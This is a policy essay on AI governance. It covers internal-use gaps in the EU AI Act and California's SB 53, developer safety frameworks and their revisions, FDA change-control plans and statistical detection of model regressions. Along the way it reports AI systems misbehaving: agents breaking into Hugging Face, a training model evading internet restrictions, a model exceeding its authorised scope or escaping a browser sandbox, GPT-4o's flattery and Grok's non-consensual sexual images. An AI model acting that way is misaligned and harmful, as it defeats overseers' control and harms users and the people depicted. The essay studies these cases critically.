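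The Act also exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this protects work such as studying a model deliberately trained to behave badly, but not a system that helps a company build its next commercial model. A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes into service. Pistillo reads it as ending when internal use begins, but there may be no clear date when an experiment becomes part of a company's daily work.

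The Act's territorial limits may leave a larger gap than these exemptions. An American developer can use its unreleased models entirely in the United States. Pistillo suggests that EU law could still apply if the developer's staff in Europe used the system or results it produced elsewhere. Both possibilities depend on the rules for AI systems, whose heaviest duties apply only to high-risk uses. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, does not include designing AI experiments. The developer could therefore fall within the Act's scope and still have few duties, unless the model itself counts as placed on the EU market.

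Kwon and Casper criticise California's law for leaving "extensively" undefined, since a company cannot tell how much internal use triggers a review. The law does leave the word undefined, but the word appears in only one of the ten topics that a framework must cover. A company must manage risk from internal use and send summaries to the state regardless of how much it uses the model. A more serious weakness is that the law requires a company to summarise "any assessment" it makes, but does not say how often the company must make one or how thorough the assessment must be.

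Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and would ban them from deploying systems that did not comply. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not apply to a system used only by its developer.

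### Assessments that fall behind

Kwon and Casper describe an internal system that passes an assessment in January. In February, engineers retrain it every day and connect it to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new report.

The EU Code tries to deal with this by requiring an updated Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has gained tools or more computing power for each answer. But the provider judges whether a change is material. In California, the company likewise decides when it has modified a model enough to require a new transparency report, and it must publish one only if it releases the modified model.

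California requires a summary of internal risk every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses and communicates to the state in writing. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries simply as quarterly. Even a quarterly summary could cover more than 400 versions of an internal model if a company retrained it every five hours, as Cursor does with its public Composer model.

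Composer, a public product, changes several times a day, which also casts some doubt on Kwon and Casper's claim that internal systems change faster because no customers depend on a stable version. They offer no measurements to support the claim. Outsiders can notice when a public product gets worse, as users of Claude Code did in 2026, but only the company's own staff are likely to notice when an internal system does.

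### What regulators cannot see

Customers, researchers and journalists can draw attention to problems with a public model, but a regulator has no such help with an internal one. It can demand documents from a company that the law covers, but it may need those documents to find out whether the law covers the company. New York's register will list the large frontier developers, but not the models they use internally.

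SB 53 gives California's officials summaries of internal risk assessments, but not the test results behind them or any procedure for checking the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. According to a September 2025 California Assembly analysis, legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

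Kwon and Casper conclude that officials must take the companies' summaries at face value. A company that lied in a summary would risk a fine, because California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. But the state would probably learn of the lie only from an employee, and SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes dealing with critical safety risks. An engineer who uses the model every day might not be protected for reporting a problem, though California's general whistleblower law might still apply.

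Kwon and Casper say that the EU's AI Office would receive a company's general framework for an internal model but no detailed Model Report, because that report is due only when a model goes on the market. This seems hard to reconcile with their view that most general-purpose models in internal use count as placed on the market once the company builds them into a system. If they are right about that, the company should owe a Model Report as well. The Commission could clear up much of this by stating in its guidelines whether it expects Model Reports for models that never leave the company.

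### The case against wider duties

Stricter rules on internal use could hinder research, including research on safety. Scientists try out many versions of a model and abandon most of them, and reporting on each one would slow them down. Kwon and Casper acknowledge this risk and suggest basing duties on whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with fewer safeguards.

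Reliance is probably the best of these tests, because a company does not rely on a model it is only experimenting with. Reduced safeguards would be a poor test on its own, since safety researchers often need models without them. Officials would have to depend on the company to tell them how it used each system. As an alternative, Kwon and Casper mention a limit on the total computing power used to run a model. This would be easier to check, but a model used heavily to summarise meetings might exceed the limit while a dangerous model used sparingly stayed under it.

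Companies also have good reason to protect trade secrets. A detailed report might reveal how a developer trains its models, and competitors or foreign intelligence services could try to steal it from the government. SB 53 exempts reports on internal use from California's public records law and limits access to officials who need to see them. Kwon and Casper add that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle confidential information. But those regulators have secure facilities and specialist staff, and a state office that receives AI reports would need both before it could safely ask for more than summaries.

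The remaining objection is that these duties would burden companies. Kwon and Casper reply that companies would only have to extend precautions they already take for public models. They understate the work. By their own account, internal systems have different permissions, change often and split into many variants, so a test of the public version may reveal little about them. The $500 million revenue threshold spares small companies. For large ones, much of the burden would come from delay, since a company that pauses to assess an internal research system may fall behind a competitor that does not.

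Kwon and Casper suggest that a government could restrict a company's public releases until it showed that its internal use complied with the rules. This would give a large developer a much stronger reason to comply than a $1 million fine would. It would have less effect on a company that earned more by keeping its best model to itself.

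## Limits that developers set for themselves

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, but the developers decide most of what goes into it. Developers wrote such documents before any law required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy's third version.

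### From a named danger to a release

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first chooses which capabilities to track. A capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, and there must be a way to measure a model's progress along that route. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far higher bar than SB 53 sets for catastrophic risk. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

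OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it can, for example, attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

Tests often do not show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to assess the risk, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

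OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical, so the framework required it to halt further development of any model that reached that threshold until it had.

The last step is deciding whether to release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's senior staff makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic consults on changes to its policy.

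The two people at Anthropic who judge whether a model meets the standard can also propose changes to the policy, including to the standard itself. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks only whether the company followed its procedures.

Companies have changed these rules often. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In May 2025 Anthropic first applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, and that same month it stopped requiring them to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on employees stealing a model. The argument may be sound, but Anthropic did not need outside approval to make the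 change.

Anthropic has also reported breaking its own rules. In October 2024, it admitted in its public log that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not provide, Anthropic would first try temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

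Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped this general pledge. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding measures are in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The company still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both of which concern models that could dramatically speed up AI research:

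- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

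Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade others to act when a model came near one. It added that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped in 2023, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company to implement. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

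Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it considered that contrary to the spirit of the policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI accepts part of this reasoning and prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report, but GovAI points out that both still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

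The timing supports a harsher reading, that Anthropic kept the pledge but withdrew it before compliance became a heavy burden. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and reckless rivals pressed on, had not yet arisen. It had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at what it called reasonable cost.

Under version 2.2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold. The remaining threshold for automated research would be reached only by a model that could compress two years of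 AI progress into one.

Version 3.0 also introduced a separate threshold for models in a position to sabotage the company's work, so the change was not simply a retreat. Anthropic had already published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6. But it reworded the research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall rate of progress stays level. That could happen if other sources of progress were declining.

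In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that its promises do not cover. Anthropic may well mean this, but an outsider would find it hard to use that sentence to show that the company had broken its word.

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's earlier pledge already had an exception. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, creating a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

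Before version 3.0, Anthropic would stop unless a reckless competitor gave it a reason to continue. Version 3.0 allows it to continue unless it has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors are demonstrably careful. If even one careless rival has a comparable model, neither condition is met.

OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the company may change its requirements if a competing laboratory releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

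The case for such clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little. Suppose a rival sells a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon. Anyone Claude refuses can go to the rival, so Claude's refusal prevents few attacks. The safeguards still cost Anthropic money and annoy legitimate biologists, some of whom will leave for the rival. A company that loses enough customers this way has less money for safety research and less influence over regulation.

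A second model without safeguards can still add to the danger, because it may be better at the task than the first or remain available after a government has forced the first off the market. Other developers can also use the same argument. If five companies each conclude that their own contribution to the risk is small, all five may drop their safeguards, and the later ones can cite the earlier ones as justification.

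The company that would save money by relaxing its safeguards also decides whether its rival's protections are comparable. It will often know little about those protections, and Anthropic concedes that it will frequently lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Version 3.0 contains one check, which requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report if a decision to proceed depends heavily on what competitors are doing. That is better than leaving the decision to the chief executive, but the board is still responsible for a company that competes with the rival. The clauses would be easier to defend if a regulator with access to both companies' models had to agree that the condition was met.

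### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This was the first time the company had to apply its rule for Critical models.

OpenAI had recently slowed its training for another reason. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and monitored models more closely during training. The monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI's largest planned training run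 stayed on hold until 28 August. Some work on Astra continued under the new controls, but much of it was delayed.

*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold. The model had achieved a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known security flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of that material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on this test too, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the host computer.

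In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later and at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Other users get a version that refuses more requests. An automated monitor can pause or stop the model's work. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

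Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on when the rule to halt development began to apply. If the rule applied once the company could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra on 7 August until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it stopped only part of the work. If the rule applied only after a formal finding, it never required a halt, because OpenAI announced the finding and said the safeguards were sufficient at the same time. *Preparedness Framework* does not make clear when the rule applies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had warned that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

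OpenAI's own tests provide some support for the release. In tests with deliberate attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves 8.5 percent. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

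This is not an estimate of the actual danger, because real attempts are not independent and separate filters should catch some of those that get past the model. It does show why "sufficient" is a judgement. OpenAI's framework gives no figure for how many attacks may succeed, and OpenAI itself wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided the result was good enough.

OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the rewrite began as models approached or reached thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. There are good reasons to update a rule once the danger is no longer hypothetical, but revising it then meant that the rule was least able to restrain the company when it first mattered.

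The framework had some value. Because OpenAI had published a definition of Critical, it had to say publicly that its new model met that definition, and outsiders could compare the company's conduct with the text. OpenAI also delayed some work and restricted the product. The framework's effect on how OpenAI released Astra is clearer than its effect on the decision to release it.

### The model that OpenAI held back

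Later that month OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. On 18 November OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

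Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that a developer will obey its own limit even when doing so is a real setback. OpenAI had just called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, partly because the model respected such limits in tests. OpenAI could have presented the successor as an improvement in other ways and released it with more monitoring.

It is less clear that the framework caused the decision. Staying within an authorised scope is not one of its capability thresholds, although OpenAI does require protection against a model's own unauthorised actions once the model is Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure and might have held the model back without any framework. On 20 September a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI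 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November statement. The Federal Trade Commission was also already investigating the industry.

OpenAI now requires what it calls a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for the next step. OpenAI says this requirement slows its releases. A safety case makes a decision easier to check because the company must write down its reasons. But unless OpenAI publishes the case for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders cannot tell how badly the model failed or how much better a later version would have to be.

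### Grok and the images of real people

Safety frameworks deal with catastrophes, so they leave out many harms that affect one person at a time. Anthropic handles those through a separate usage policy. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, also had a usage policy. It forbade pornographic depictions of real people, but xAI's image tools largely allowed users to make them. In August 2025, the company released an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode that allowed nudity.

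In late December 2025, X, the social network that xAI owned, let people use Grok to edit pictures posted there. Many users told it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly in reply. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

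On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. People could still use Grok's separate app without paying. On 14 January X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Officials acted during the same month:

- In the United Kingdom, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Ofcom later explained that it could not investigate the images people made in the separate Grok app, because the Act does not cover every chatbot.
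- In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January and ordered the company two days later to stop producing and distributing such images.
- In the EU, the European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. It wanted to know whether X had properly assessed the risks before it added Grok's features. Fines under that law can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

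The case also led to changes in the law. In February the UK brought into force a law, passed the year before, that makes it an offence to create intimate images of adults without their consent. The EU added a ban on AI systems that produce such images to the Digital Omnibus. The ban, which can cover a general image generator like Grok, applies from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the images spread across X.

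xAI's written rule did not work as a limit, because the company had not built the product to enforce it. X's restrictions came after public anger and the threat of official action, and the first of them left the function available to anyone who paid. Fear of bad publicity, which may help keep other developers to their frameworks, worked here only after people had been harmed.

### When breaking a framework is unlawful

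A developer does not break the law merely by breaking a purely voluntary framework. The same is true of the White House Accord, a voluntary and legally unenforceable agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state can punish a developer that secretly ignores a promise in its framework. But developers may change their frameworks, and even withdraw promises, without penalty if they publish the change and their reasons.

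Enforcement also depends on which document contains the promise. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If it broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, California would probably need another ground for action. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply if, for example, Anthropic claimed to be using a safeguard that it had switched off. A statement about a plan that Anthropic later abandoned would be much harder to challenge, especially if it had called the plan a goal.

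In the EU, the duty comes from the AI Act itself. A signatory to the Code of Practice that ignores its own framework has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. It could also follow its framework fully and still break the Act if it had chosen to accept too much risk. California's Attorney General has no comparable power to reject a framework for having limits that are too weak.

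## Systems that change after release

A regulator's approval of one version of an AI system is weak evidence about the next version. Retraining a model to improve one behaviour adjusts weights that also affect other behaviours, including some that nobody will think to test again. The new version may do better on the task its engineers were working on but worse on others, and tests run on the old version cannot detect this.

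According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change generally has to apply again. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a median of 162 days between application and authorisation for AI devices in 2024. In that time, a company that retrained its model every month would produce five newer versions before the FDA authorised the one it had submitted.

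### The FDA's plans for future changes

In December 2022 Congress also allowed manufacturers to ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and then make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI device include a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The FDA kept these three parts when it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

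One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care units. It reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms.

The manufacturer lists a few specific changes that it can test in the description of modifications. In this example, it promises fewer false alarms while keeping the share of real emergencies that the software detects within a set margin of the original device's share. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the software, whether a person or the software will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

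The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four matters:

- how the company will collect new data and keep the test data away from the engineers who retrain the model
- which parts of the model it will retrain, and what will prompt it to do so
- how it will measure performance, and what results a new version must achieve
- how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards

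The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If it used only the most recent version, and allowed the share of emergencies detected to fall by up to two percentage points with each update, then after five updates the share could be ten points lower than for the device the FDA approved, without any version failing a test. If a version misses its targets because of the planned change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that version.

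In the impact assessment, the manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, and explains how one change might affect another.

The FDA describes two possible outcomes for the intensive care example. In the first, the retrained software gives fewer false alarms and stays within the margin, so the manufacturer can release it without a new application. In the second, the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must apply again before claiming this ability.

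A manufacturer that makes a change included in its plan, but not in the way the plan describes, will usually also have to apply again. Releasing a device that departs from its plan can break federal law, and the FDA can respond by seizing the device or seeking an injunction.

At least one company has used a plan to update an already authorised device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original. No patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets, and the developers checked that the new version did no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

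### Uptake and recalls

Most AI devices have no such plan. Of the 168 that the FDA authorised in 2024, Almarie and colleagues found a plan for only 28, or 16.7 percent. Low uptake was to be expected that year, because the final guidance came out in December. But *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers devices from 2023 to 2025, and most manufacturers in that study did not use a plan either, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Some manufacturers may intend to leave their models fixed. That avoids the risks of retraining, but a fixed model can still become less accurate as hospitals change their equipment and treat different patients.

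Recalls give some idea of how devices perform after authorisation. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8 percent) were recalled, at a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. This figure alone does not show how many recalls followed an update.

Only 13 of those 43 devices had a reported study of their clinical performance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information about such studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. This association does not prove that a study would have prevented the recalls, because a careless manufacturer might both skip the study and build a worse product.

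HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 authorised AI devices and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three. This also makes change control less useful. A manufacturer can show that its new version performs as well as the original, but if nobody measured whether the original helped patients, the comparison shows little about whether the new version does.

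### Planned and unplanned changes in the EU

The EU AI Act also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not plan for in that assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification.

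If a system keeps learning after release, the provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing in its original documentation the expected changes and the measures that will keep the system compliant. This resembles the FDA's plan, but for most uses in Annex III the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A company that sells hiring software could therefore approve its own plan for future changes.

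Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. Suppose hiring software wrongly gives low scores to graduates of one university. Employers hire few of them, and the provider then retrains the software on records of who was hired. The new version learns the same mistake from records that seem to confirm it.

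Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to plan for monitoring after sale, and to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. This will be difficult for hiring software, because employers rarely learn whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. These duties do not yet apply, and neither do the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

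The Commission's threshold for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model, one third of the original training compute, is simple to apply, but many changes that affect safety use little or no compute.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg list ways to customise a model, from writing a special prompt to training it on new data. A company can also connect a model to its own documents, which the model consults before answering. In one of their examples, a factory does this to help its maintenance workers, but the documents are out of date and the advice puts the workers in danger. The factory has done no training, so its change would count as zero under the Commission's guideline.

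Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", in which the company looks for risks that its change introduces or makes worse. This could catch a dangerous change that uses little compute, although officials would find a company's judgement harder to check than an amount of compute. They also suggest developers keep the original version of each model. If a customised model causes harm, investigators could run the original under the same conditions to see whether it has the same fault.

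### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Neither the EU nor the United States requires a developer to get advance approval for how a general chatbot may change. Even signatories to the EU's Code of Practice judge for themselves which changes are material enough to report.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows how a developer's own checks can fail. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

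One of the changes rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had run automated tests of the updated model's mathematics, programming and conversation, and safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff had also talked to the model, and a small number of ordinary users had tried it. The automated results were generally good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to rely on the favourable numbers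 rather than the testers' impressions.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and the company's own monitoring had made it clear that the model's flattery was a problem. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

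OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when other results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it promised to announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

These promises partly overlap with the FDA's modification protocol. But OpenAI can change them, and no outside body has to agree on what an update may alter or what results it must achieve. A full FDA-style plan would be hard to write for a chatbot, because such plans depend on a stated use and on tests with correct answers. A regulator could still ask for a narrower plan, such as one requiring that no update make a chatbot more likely to encourage people to stop taking their medication.

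### Detecting a worse version

To enforce such a rule, someone would have to compare how often the old and new versions fail. Suppose that the old version gives harmful encouragement in 1.0 percent of the relevant conversations, and the new version does so in 1.5 percent. A tester takes a random sample from each version and counts the failures. The standard formula for the number of conversations needed from each is:

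n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 0.010 and 0.015. The value of z₁ depends on how often the tester will accept a false alarm. It is 1.96 for a significance level of 5 percent, at which two equally good versions would appear to differ one time in twenty. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, its chance of detecting a real rise of this size. It is 0.842 for 80 percent power.

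n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.0099 + 0.014775) / 0.005² ≈ 7,750

The tester therefore needs about 7,750 conversations from each version, or 15,500 in total, and would still miss one in five such rises. At two minutes per conversation, one person would need about 517 hours, or 13 working weeks, to judge them all, while Cursor can replace its Composer model in five hours.

Rarer failures need far larger samples, even when they rise by the same proportion:

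| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Conversations needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.5% | 7,750 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,400 |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 785,000 |

In each row, the tester expects to find about 80 failures in the old version and nearly 120 in the new one. With fewer failures, it would be too hard to tell a real rise from chance. When failures are ten times rarer, the tester needs about ten times as many conversations to find the same number.

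An automated grader can read conversations much faster than a person, but its mistakes mean the tester needs a larger sample. Suppose the grader catches every real failure but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the good conversations. The two versions would then appear to fail in 2.98 and 3.47 percent of conversations, and the tester would need about 20,400 conversations from each.

A developer has plenty of conversations to sample. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI. If each had one relevant conversation a week, a rise in the failure rate from 1.0 to 1.5 percent would mean 2.5 million more failures every week. But a larger sample would not have revealed the flattery in GPT-4o before release, because OpenAI did not count flattery as a failure in any of its release tests.

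### Memory and continuous learning

The calculation assumes that everyone who uses a version interacts with the same system. A chatbot with memory behaves differently for each user, and a model that kept learning from each person separately would vary even more. OpenAI found that memory had made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

A tester could not realistically check each user's system separately. Someone who had ten conversations a day would need more than two years to have 7,750 of them. Averages across all users can also hide serious harm to a few. If an update raised the failure rate from 1 to 6 percent for the 10 percent of users whose stored memories mention a mental-health problem, and left everyone else at 1 percent, the overall rate would rise only to 1.5 percent.

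If the tester knew to sample only the affected users, the same formula gives about 210 conversations per version, though the formula is imprecise for samples this small. Reading people's stored memories to find those users would invade their privacy. Testers could create accounts with invented memories instead, but they would have to guess which memories matter.

The FDA has considered similar problems with medical devices. Its guidance allows a plan to include changes that differ between hospitals or patients, if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify them. The agency will also consider devices that update themselves automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. Under a comparable limit, a chatbot might be allowed to learn a user's preferred language and level of detail but not to change how it responds to talk of suicide.

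Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors monitor systems continuously after release. Someone would first set a measurable limit, such as a maximum rate of unsafe answers, and auditors would then keep estimating the risk that the system exceeds it. This suits a constantly changing system better than a single test does, but people have to agree on the limit.

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, shows how hard it can be to agree on a standard for an AI system. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a given score was equally accurate for each racial group. They disagreed about what fairness required, so more monitoring would not have resolved this. Auditors of a chatbot would similarly have to decide when sympathy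 becomes flattery.

Continuous learning would also make a bad update harder to undo. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update in about a day because it could return everyone to an earlier version. If each user's model had its own weights, the company would have to store earlier copies of every model and work out when each one had started to go wrong. Restoring an earlier copy would also erase anything useful the model had learned since that copy was made.

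## Reporting and investigating incidents

A developer can't withdraw a faulty model until somebody notices the fault, and other developers may repeat it unless they hear about it. Somebody has to detect the problem, decide how serious it is, report it to an authority, investigate the cause and publish the lesson. Each step depends on the one before, so if a company classifies an event as minor, it files no report and the authority has no reason to investigate.

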